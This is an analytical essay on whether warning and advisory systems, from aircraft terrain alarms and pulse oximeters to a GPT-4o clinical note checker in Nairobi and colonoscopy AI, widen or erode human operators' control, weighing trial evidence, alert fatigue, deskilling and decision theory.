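A warning can work only if the operator has time to notice it, decide and act, and the machine then has time to respond. An airliner's terrain caution can leave a minute, which is enough for two pilots to check the display and climb. A collision warning in a car at 40 mph leaves the driver about two and a half seconds, and enough drivers respond to prevent a quarter of rear-end crashes. In a skid, there is too little time for a warning to help.

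Extra time doesn't help an operator who can't respond. Del Bagno's five seconds would have been plenty for an alert pilot. The case for automatic action is therefore strongest in fighters, where manoeuvres that bring the aircraft close to the ground can also make the pilot lose consciousness. Drivers are seldom unconscious, but they are often looking at something else, and automatic braking can likewise act when they don't respond.

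The remaining consideration is what happens when the machine is wrong. Leaving aside cases in which the automatic action itself fails, it is better than a warning alone when:

chance the danger is real × chance the operator doesn't respond × harm of a crash > chance it is false × harm of a wrong intervention

Suppose drivers respond to half of the genuine warnings from a car's warning system. If the system is right half the time, automatic braking is worthwhile when a crash is more than twice as bad as a false stop. If it is right only one time in ten, a crash has to be more than 18 times as bad. That condition is easy to meet in a car park, where a false stop does almost no harm, but much harder to meet for a loaded truck on a motorway, where a false stop can cause the kind of crash the system is supposed to prevent.

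Designers can change this comparison. Auto GCAS waits until a capable pilot would already have acted, so when it intervenes, it is more likely that the danger is real and that nobody is responding to it. ESC makes small interventions based on the driver's steering, so a mistaken one does less harm. Early braking at high speed has neither advantage. At that speed, a carmaker can still warn the driver early and delay the hardest braking, so that an attentive driver still has the chance to steer.

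## Alerts for clinicians, from pulse oximeters to AI checks

Hospitals and clinics also use advisory systems, and researchers can test them more rigorously than terrain warnings. Medical researchers have randomly assigned patients to have an alarm or not, whereas no airline could fit warnings to a random half of its aircraft and count the crashes. If the groups are large enough, random assignment tends to even out other things that might explain a difference, such as better training or newer equipment.

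### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines red and infrared light through the tissue. It calculates the blood's oxygen level from the amount of each light that gets through, and sounds an alarm if the level drops too low. Without one, an anaesthetist has to watch for signs such as blue lips or send a blood sample for analysis.

When the alarm sounds, the anaesthetist still has to find out why the patient's oxygen is falling and treat the cause. The breathing tube may have slipped, or the lungs may be failing. Bainbridge's complaint about operators who merely turn a signal into a movement therefore hardly applies here.

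The largest trial of pulse oximeters, which Moller and colleagues published in 1993, covered 20,802 surgical patients. Staff detected low blood oxygen 19 times as often with an oximeter as without one, according to the German study *Risk factors for postoperative hypoxemia during transport to the postanesthesia care unit*. The review *Pulse oximetry* reports that fewer patients in the oximeter group had myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. But complications after surgery and deaths in hospital were about equally common in both groups.

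The figure of 19 measures what the staff knew, and they could have known more without acting on it usefully. To test whether the knowledge helped patients, a study also has to record the oxygen levels of patients whose anaesthetists can't see the readings. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, cites a systematic review of randomised trials in which oximetry reduced hypoxaemia by 33 to 67 per cent. Keeping the patient's oxygen up is one of an anaesthetist's aims, so this is good evidence that the device widens their control, even without a proven effect on deaths.

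The trials were far too small to settle the question of deaths. For a rare outcome, a trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect needs roughly:

patients in each group = 16 × average risk in the two groups ÷ (difference in risk)²

| Risk without the alarm | Risk if the alarm halves it | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 48,000 |
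| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 480,000 |

If 1 patient in 10,000 died of an oxygen problem that an oximeter could have revealed, Moller's trial would have had about one such death in the group without the device. Counting all hospital deaths doesn't help much, because many patients die of their illness or the operation itself, and an oximeter can't prevent those deaths.

A later trial by Ochroch and colleagues, described in the same review, may show this kind of dilution. It compared continuous with occasional monitoring in 1,219 patients on a ward after surgery. Similar shares of each group went on to intensive care, 6.7 per cent with continuous monitoring and 8.5 per cent with occasional monitoring. But fewer of the continuously monitored patients went there because of lung problems, the kind of problem an oximeter is likely to catch.

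Anaesthesia became much safer over the decades in which oximeters spread, but drugs, training and other monitors improved as well. As with terrain crashes, the historical record therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the device. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* rejects before-and-after studies as proof for this reason. The 2026 review *Pulse Oximetry—A Perioperative Perspective* claims that oximetry reduces mortality, which is plausible but goes further than the trials do. The question may stay open, since the World Health Organization's surgical checklist now includes the device and few hospitals would agree to withhold it from half a million patients.

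### An AI that checks the notes

An oximeter measures one thing, while AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, checks almost everything a clinician writes down during a visit. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice, and often works without a doctor nearby. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Penda and OpenAI, describes the tool, which runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

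The tool checks the record whenever the clinician finishes typing in the field for the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician has to acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can then leave the record unchanged.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool works only from what clinicians type, so it could not have detected the sound itself. If her account is right, this is a good example of a machine adding to a clinician's control.

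Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. At first the tool checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert set off a new check before the clinician had finished typing, and this sometimes repeated in a cycle. Penda also relaxed the threshold for incomplete patient histories, because the tool required more detail than clinicians could realistically record.

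### The 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
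|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28 per cent | 19 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Choice of tests | 35 per cent | 31 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Diagnosis | 35 per cent | 29 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Treatment | 57 per cent | 49 per cent | 13 per cent |

The two columns of error rates are calculated from figures that Korom and colleagues report: the relative reductions and the number of visits it took to avoid one error. The rates are high even with the tool, but the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

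Random disagreement of this kind tends to make a difference between the groups harder to detect. A more worrying problem is that the physicians judged only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would probably have scored better. This could explain part of the largest improvement, which was in history-taking.

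OpenAI paid for the study, helped with the analysis and chose the physicians who did the rating. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have distorted the results, but I would still want an independent trial before relying on them.

In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

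Among the cases Penda reviewed, one patient died in each group. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The tool was running silently in that group for comparison and had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. The other was a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Someone had measured the baby's oxygen, presumably with an oximeter, and entered it in the record. The tool produced red alerts that recommended giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not always appear on the screen early in the rollout.

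### Coaching and the freedom to refuse

For the first month the tool made little difference to what clinicians did. Between 35 and 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, and started coaching clinicians. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. Clinicians with the tool made 4 per cent fewer treatment errors in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 per cent fewer afterwards.

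The coaching included telling each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. Clinicians officially keep full control over every decision, but when managers count unresolved alerts, clinicians have less freedom to overrule the tool and a reason to type whatever turns the alert green. One complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting everything. If that clinician was right, a sound decision counted against them.

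### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a more independent test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Nobody received extra incentives to use the tool.

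The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

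The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients were in the group with the tool and 401 were in the group without it. Neither figure is convincing evidence that AI Consult helped or harmed patients.

The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so it could reliably detect only a very large benefit. By the formula used for the oximeter, detecting a fall of a quarter would take about 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

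Clinicians in the control group may also have performed better than usual. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, in the same network of clinics, so some of them had probably just used the tool for eleven weeks. If they learned anything lasting from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's value.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 70 per cent higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The tool therefore seems to help clinicians recognise and correct mistakes, which is part of operator control. But the evidence is still inconclusive on whether it helps patients recover, which is the outcome clinicians want.

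### Ignored alerts and wrong advice

The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses came from the 805 cases in which they rejected some or all of it, or about 65 per cent of those cases.

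Pilots who doubt a terrain warning can point out that most such warnings are false. Clinicians at Penda can't say this about AI Consult, although "appropriate" is an easier standard to meet than "genuine danger". The number of alerts may be a better explanation. The tool's first check came up red for at least one field in 45 per cent of visits early in the 2025 study and 35 per cent by the end. The typical clinician with the tool had 395 visits, so they would have met a red alert in roughly 150 of them in eleven weeks, whereas an airline pilot hears about one terrain alert in a career.

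People who get this many alerts can stop paying attention to them even when most are correct. Penda's clinicians mentioned this problem, known in medicine as alert fatigue, in their survey. The alerts about tests were also less useful than those about diagnoses. When the final check on a diagnosis was red, the physicians found an error in 46 per cent of visits, compared with 21 per cent when it was green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29 and 31 per cent, so a red alert did not indicate a higher chance of error. Penda could probably turn most of its red alerts about tests into yellow ones without losing much.

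Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias. The panel rated only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If clinicians followed bad advice, fully or partly, at the same rate as advice in general, they would have acted on about 32 of the 42. The trial's reviewers judged no serious adverse event to be related to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

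*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. The paper's own study followed doctors who had got used to such support and then had to work without it.

### Taking the help away

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, since doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. An AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

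Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the day. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
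|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| With AI on | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

The last row of the table makes me doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, I would expect them to do at least as well with AI as they had before it arrived. With AI, they found adenomas in fewer patients than before, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Either the AI made up for only half of what the doctors had lost, or something else about the examinations had changed.

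Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, but the study did not record how long they spent looking. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which often happens after an unusually good period. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

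Age can't account for much of the fall, although the patients were also a little younger afterwards. Doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the missed adenomas may mostly have been less dangerous.

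Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill, but habits of attention can change faster. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort from searching the screen to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In a letter printed beside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less and mistook normal tissue for growths more often. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

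Other findings are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about the long-term effect of AI on doctors' performance. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection for doctors at every skill level. Higher detection is better for patients, but rates measured with the AI on don't show whether doctors have become better or worse at searching on their own. If they have become worse, the AI gives them more control while it works but leaves them with less than they had before if it fails.

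The order of events may explain part of the difference between the Polish results and Penda's. A colonoscopy system marks a growth while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor can wait for the mark. AI Consult responds after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician has to think first. During the 2025 study, its early red alerts became less common among clinicians who could see them but not among those who couldn't, which suggests that clinicians learned from the corrections. Or they may only have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool.

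Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI off, and that hospitals measure their performance with and without it. Penda may find the practice hard to accept. Robert Korom, who led the 2025 study, told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." But Penda could already do the measuring if it hid the alerts from a few randomly chosen clinicians for a month while the tool ran silently. Physicians could then compare those clinicians' unaided decisions with those of colleagues who had never used the tool.

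## What the designs share, and whether control is zero-sum

AI tools in clinics give far more advice than terrain warnings do, but have shown less benefit so far. The table compares them with the other systems.

| System | What it detects that the operator may miss | Who chooses the action | Who performs it | How often it alerts or acts | Can the operator override it? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
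| Terrain warning (TAWS) | Ground ahead, in cloud or darkness | The system calls for a climb; the pilot decides | Pilot | Less than once in a typical airline career | Yes | Terrain crashes down by an estimated 40 to 80 per cent |
| Traffic collision avoidance (TCAS) | Another aircraft's distance and altitude | The system, and rules tell the pilot to obey | Pilot, or autopilot on some aircraft | Rarely, and mostly to level off | Only if obeying would be dangerous | Crews followed 55 per cent of RAs properly; this measures compliance, not collisions |
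| Auto GCAS in fighters | A coming crash, even if the pilot is unconscious | Computer | Computer | Only at the last moment | Yes | At least 13 pilots saved |
| Automatic braking in cars | A fast-closing gap ahead | Computer | Computer | When a crash is near | Varies by car | 50 per cent fewer rear-end crashes, with a warning as well |
| Stability control in cars | The start of a skid | Driver chooses the path; computer chooses the braking | Driver steers; computer brakes | In a skid | Varies by car | Fatal crash risk down by 33 per cent |
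| Pulse oximeter | Falling blood oxygen | Anaesthetist | Anaesthetist | When oxygen drops below a limit | Yes | 33 to 67 per cent less hypoxaemia; no proven effect on deaths |
| AI Consult in clinics | Mistakes and gaps in the clinician's notes | Clinician | Clinician | Red alert at the first check in 35 to 45 per cent of visits | Yes, but managers counted unresolved alerts | Better-rated decisions; no clear effect on patients |
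| AI in colonoscopy | Growths on the screen | Doctor | Doctor | Throughout the examination | Yes | More growths found in US hospitals; unaided detection fell in Poland |

The last column mixes different kinds of evidence, so it is a poor guide to which system does the most good. Randomised trials tested the oximeter and AI Consult, while the terrain figure is an estimate from accident trends and the fighter figure comes from the manufacturer.

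### Which features matter

A machine can help only if it adds something the operator lacks, and separate data is the surest way to do that. When unusual air pressure left an airliner 1,400 feet lower than its altimeter showed, GPWS exposed the error because its radio altimeter measured the distance to the ground directly. A system without separate data can still help, but it can catch only mistakes in reasoning or attention. AI Consult, for example, works from the clinician's notes. It can point out that a diagnosis doesn't fit them, but if the clinician records the wrong temperature, the tool will use it too.

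Most of the successful systems are silent in normal work, which limits distraction. But rare alerts aren't necessarily credible. Terrain alerts are rare, yet most are false, and operators disregard many of them. Operators also disregard many of AI Consult's red alerts, which are common and mostly sound. Nor is silence required for a design to work, since the oximeter helps even though it displays a reading throughout an operation.

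A single simple response matters most when time is short. A pilot with an RA has about five seconds to start climbing or descending, which leaves no time to work out what to do. An anaesthetist who hears the oximeter often has time to look for the cause.

Operators need to stay in practice at a job if they must take it over when the machine fails. Pilots fly or supervise every approach whether or not the terrain warning works, so the warning takes away little practice. A doctor who waits for a computer to mark growths may get less practice at searching for them. Stability control takes away almost no practice, because drivers could never brake the four wheels separately.

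Safety doesn't require the operator to act. Automatic braking, for example, prevented more crashes than warnings did. But this report counts operators as in control only if they choose and perform the action, and an unconscious fighter pilot does neither. Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds to save the pilot, who can then fly again.

A machine seems to widen an operator's control only if it adds knowledge or attention that the operator lacks while a workable action is still available. In Paris, the terrain system added nothing on the first approach. On Mount Illimani, GPWS would have detected the mountain but left too little time to climb over it. The machine also has to prevent more harm than its errors cause.

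### When the machine fails

All of these machines fail sometimes, and operators who depend on them may cope badly. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments and concluded that operators cope worse with a failure when the machine has been doing more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect because, as they explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

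Each experiment compared at least two versions of a task with different amounts of automation. The researchers ranked the versions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that versions with more automation always ranked higher on performance, and −1 means that they always ranked lower.

| Outcome | Agreement with more automation |
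|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the machine failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

These scores show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. A machine that slows a person's recovery by one second in every experiment would score the same as one that slows it by a minute.

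The drawbacks were greatest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that made this change, the score for routine performance was +0.68 and the score after a failure was −0.90. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six, so it isn't very reliable. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible: people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of what is going on.

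A terrain display analyses information, whereas "pull up" selects an action, so the warning is on the riskier side of the line between the two. But in most of these experiments the machine did much of the routine work before it failed, and a terrain warning does none of the routine flying. If it fails to sound, the crew is no worse off than a crew without one, unless the pilots had stopped checking their height because they expected an alarm.

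Researchers disagree about whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer helped the crews carry out procedures at different levels of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and on one measure it improved their awareness.

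Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer helping the crew kept working. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and the operators' ratings fit the predicted trade-off. These are good objections to the study as a test of the lumberjack effect. But a failure outside the computer is a useful test for alerting systems, because a terrain warning is also meant to help when something else has gone wrong.

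The critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, raise a more basic doubt about whether experiments like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings and call the question open.

Earl Wiener, who with Curry drew the two axes of automation, had also suspected that automation replaces small errors with large blunders. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reports a simulator study that didn't support this suspicion. The study compared airline crews in a traditional DC-9 with crews in an MD-88, a related aircraft with a more automated cockpit, and found no significant difference in how severe their errors were.

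A newer experiment fits the 2014 pattern. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the computer highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students who had the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

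Better displays might reduce this drawback. NASA lecture slides recommend transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing. The 2014 analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### Why free information should help

Decision theory gives a general reason to expect advice to help. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower an ideal decision-maker's expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their chances. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

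The proof compares two quantities:

- With the signal: Σ P(s) × max E(value of action | s)
- Without the signal: max Σ P(s) × E(value of action | s)

Here s is what the signal indicates, such as alarm or silence, P(s) is its probability, and "max" means taking the best available action. The decision-maker can pick a different action for each s with the signal, but has to pick one action for all of them without it. The first quantity can't be smaller, because someone who gets the signal can always ignore it. It is larger if at least one possible signal would make a different action better.

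Suppose that in a million flights, ten are heading for high ground that the crew doesn't know about. An alarm sounds on eight of the ten and on 56 safe flights, so 1 alert in 8 is genuine. Every climb, needed or not, does one unit of harm, a crash does 10,000, and climbing always prevents the crash.

| Policy | Crashes | Climbs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, never climb | 10 | 0 | 100,000 |
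| No alarm, always climb | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarm, climb when it sounds | 2 | 64 | 20,064 |
| Alarm, always ignore it | 10 | 0 | 100,000 |

The best policy has a loss of 100,000 units without the alarm and about 20,000 with it, so the alarm reduces the loss by about 80,000. An ideal crew would ignore a useless alarm, so it would do no harm.

The 80,000 is also an upper limit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines a signal's value as the improvement an ideal decision-maker could get from it, and notes that nobody limited to the same signals can do better. Real crews will usually do worse. If they climbed on only half of the alerts, genuine and false alike, the alarm would be worth about 40,000.

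### Where real alerts break the conditions

Real alerts nearly always take some attention. In the example, the 64 alerts save about 80,000 units, or 1,250 each. The distraction from each alert would have to be as bad as 1,250 needless climbs to cancel that benefit, which is possible only if it sometimes causes an accident. If an alarm sounds thousands of times for each genuine danger, a much smaller distraction could cancel its benefit. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz, 2013) describes how a computer can help with this problem by calculating the value of displaying a piece of information and controlling how much a screen shows to flight controllers at NASA's Mission Control in Houston.

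People also misjudge how reliable an alert is. A crew that thinks only 1 alert in 20,000 is genuine will ignore it, since a climb wouldn't seem worthwhile. They lose the alarm's whole benefit but are no worse off than a crew without one. Too much trust can be more harmful. Suppose crews with an alarm become careless about their height because they expect it to catch every mistake. The alarm misses 2 dangerous flights in 10, so if carelessness raised the number of dangerous flights from 10 to 50, there would be 10 crashes, as many as without the alarm. If the number rose above 50, the alarm would do net harm.

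Good's proof doesn't cover that kind of carelessness. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) says the theorem requires, among other things, that the decision-maker's actions not change the probabilities of the states they are trying to learn about, and that information can otherwise lower expected utility. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the result, as usually stated, "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions.

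Penalties for ignoring an alert break another condition, that the decision-maker must be free to ignore the signal. Suppose that only 1 alert in 20,000 is genuine. Ignoring an alert then does half a unit of expected harm and climbing does a full unit, so the crew should ignore it. If the airline punishes them for ignoring it, and the punishment feels worse to them than half a unit of harm, they will climb. Each alert then makes things worse by half a unit on average. Penda's clinicians faced a mild version of this when managers counted their unresolved alerts.

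Crews may also have only a vague idea of an alert's reliability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. This matters little for terrain warnings, because a pilot who knows only that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 8 alerts are genuine should climb even if the true rate is 1 in 50. It matters more for an adviser that may or may not be accurate enough to obey.

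The theorem also concerns a single decision-maker. At Überlingen the Tupolev captain could ignore the RA and did, which cancelled the effect of the Boeing crew's correct response. When several people have to coordinate, a signal that everyone must follow can be more useful than one that each person may ignore.

### Shneiderman's case for having both

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers can combine high automation with high human control. He thinks Sheridan's ten-step scale misled designers into treating the two as opposite ends of one line, and he draws them as separate axes. Wiener and Curry's diagram also had two axes, but both measured automation.

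His example of pain relief after surgery shows how the axes work:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a timer blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a computer uses sensors and machine learning to set a safe dose |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine chooses doses from body sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels |

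The design at the upper right relieves the patient's pain better and more safely, but it refuses some of the patient's requests. Because the patient has less say over the dose but more over how they feel, Shneiderman's "human control" is closer to control over the outcome than to authority over the machine.

Shneiderman doesn't use the term "control" consistently, though. He lists anti-lock brakes among systems with low human control, because they have to act faster than a driver can. Later he gives them as an example of high automation with high control, because they help drivers keep their grip on the road. Both descriptions make sense, since the driver doesn't control the pulsing of the brakes but does have more control over where the car goes. Shneiderman acknowledges that the field still needs objective measures of control.

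He also doesn't claim that every machine should combine the two. Airbags and pacemakers have to act without waiting for a person, while people who play the piano usually want to do it themselves. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later account of the framework, likewise says that designers should "often" pursue both. It warns of two kinds of failure, too much automation with too little human control and the reverse. Shneiderman's example of the first is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers gave authority over the aircraft to an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, and didn't describe the system in the pilots' manual or train pilots to override it.

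### Objections and replies

A sceptic can fairly object that terrain warnings and Shneiderman's lifts and cameras are all successes. Regulators required the devices that worked, and little has been written about the ones that airlines discarded. Wiener warned that systems meant to reduce errors tend to create new ones, and that calling a device "good for safety" isn't enough to justify it.

The zero-sum claim covers every case, so one clear counterexample refutes it, however that case was chosen. The crew that GPWS warned at 11,000 feet is a good one. But we can't infer from the successes how common such cases are, or that the next machine will be one of them. The propeller device on the Nord 262, for example, left its crew with less control than they would have had without it.

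A stronger objection is that a terrain computer gained capability but almost no authority, so the pilots gave up almost none. On this view, the zero-sum claim is about who has the final say, and a machine that only gives advice doesn't test it. The objection is partly right, because at any one moment either the pilot's command or the computer's moves the controls, so authority over a single action is close to zero-sum by definition.

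But that makes the claim true only by making it much less interesting. Most people who worry about losing control to machines care about what happens to them as well as who presses the button. Control over what happens isn't simply split between a person and a machine, because outcomes also depend on chance and on what people don't know. When a crew flies towards a ridge they can't see, nobody is controlling whether the aircraft hits it. A warning gives the crew control over an outcome that would otherwise have depended on the terrain and the weather.

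Stability control is a more direct answer to the objection, because it does have authority over the car. It takes over a kind of braking that drivers could never have done themselves, and the car goes where they steer it. Auto GCAS is a weaker example, because the pilot doesn't choose the recovery.

The objection that pilots lose discretion is harder to answer. Under their procedures, pilots must climb at once when a terrain warning sounds in cloud, and must follow an RA even if a controller's instruction conflicts with it. Airlines can also check recorded flight data to see whether a crew complied. An alert that is officially advisory can therefore be close to a command in practice, with the pilot only carrying it out.

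This discretion was worth little in cloud or at night, though, when pilots can see too little to judge an alert. The pilots' own federation asks its members to follow RAs better, which suggests that many pilots accept the trade-off. Most of the authority also went to other people, the regulators, airlines and engineers who wrote the rules in advance. The individual pilot still loses discretion, which matters most to one who can see that an alert is false but worries about having to explain later why they ignored it. Keeping an exception for clear daylight, as IATA's terrain procedure does, limits the loss to situations where the pilot has little to add.

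The last objection is that terrain is an unusually easy problem. The hazard is specific, the ground doesn't move, every pilot wants to avoid it, and the right response is nearly always to climb. Wiener similarly distinguished measures against well-defined errors, such as landing on the wrong runway, from measures against vague ones, such as complacency and fatigue. GPWS is clearly the first kind, and he judged it highly effective despite the early false alarms.

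This objection is mostly right, and the other cases weaken it only a little. In traffic avoidance the hazard moves and the correct response varies, but engineers could still define both in advance. When an oximeter sounds, the anaesthetist has to choose among several causes and treatments. AI Consult covers nearly everything that can go wrong in a clinic visit, but evidence that it benefits patients is lacking. The cases refute the claim that control is always zero-sum, but they give much less support to the hope that a broad adviser will widen its user's control.

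### What an AI adviser would need

Much of the research on how people trust automation predates modern AI. Macnamara (2026) points out that the systems in the early studies followed fixed rules, so the same input always produced the same output. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and designers often build them to imitate experts. She thinks people may be especially prone to favour information from an AI over information from a person, even when the AI is less accurate. Pilots who doubt a terrain warning make the opposite mistake. An AI adviser could lead to both mistakes, with some users trusting it too much and others ignoring it.

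To avoid both mistakes, operators need to know how often the adviser is right about the kind of problem they face. This is easier to measure when the rules are fixed, because engineers can replay old accidents and see when an alarm would have sounded. If the adviser is an AI whose behaviour changes, someone has to repeat the measurements after each change. Operators also need to learn how their own cases turned out. A crew that climbs in cloud after a terrain warning can look for the peak on a map afterwards, but a clinician may never hear whether the patient recovered.

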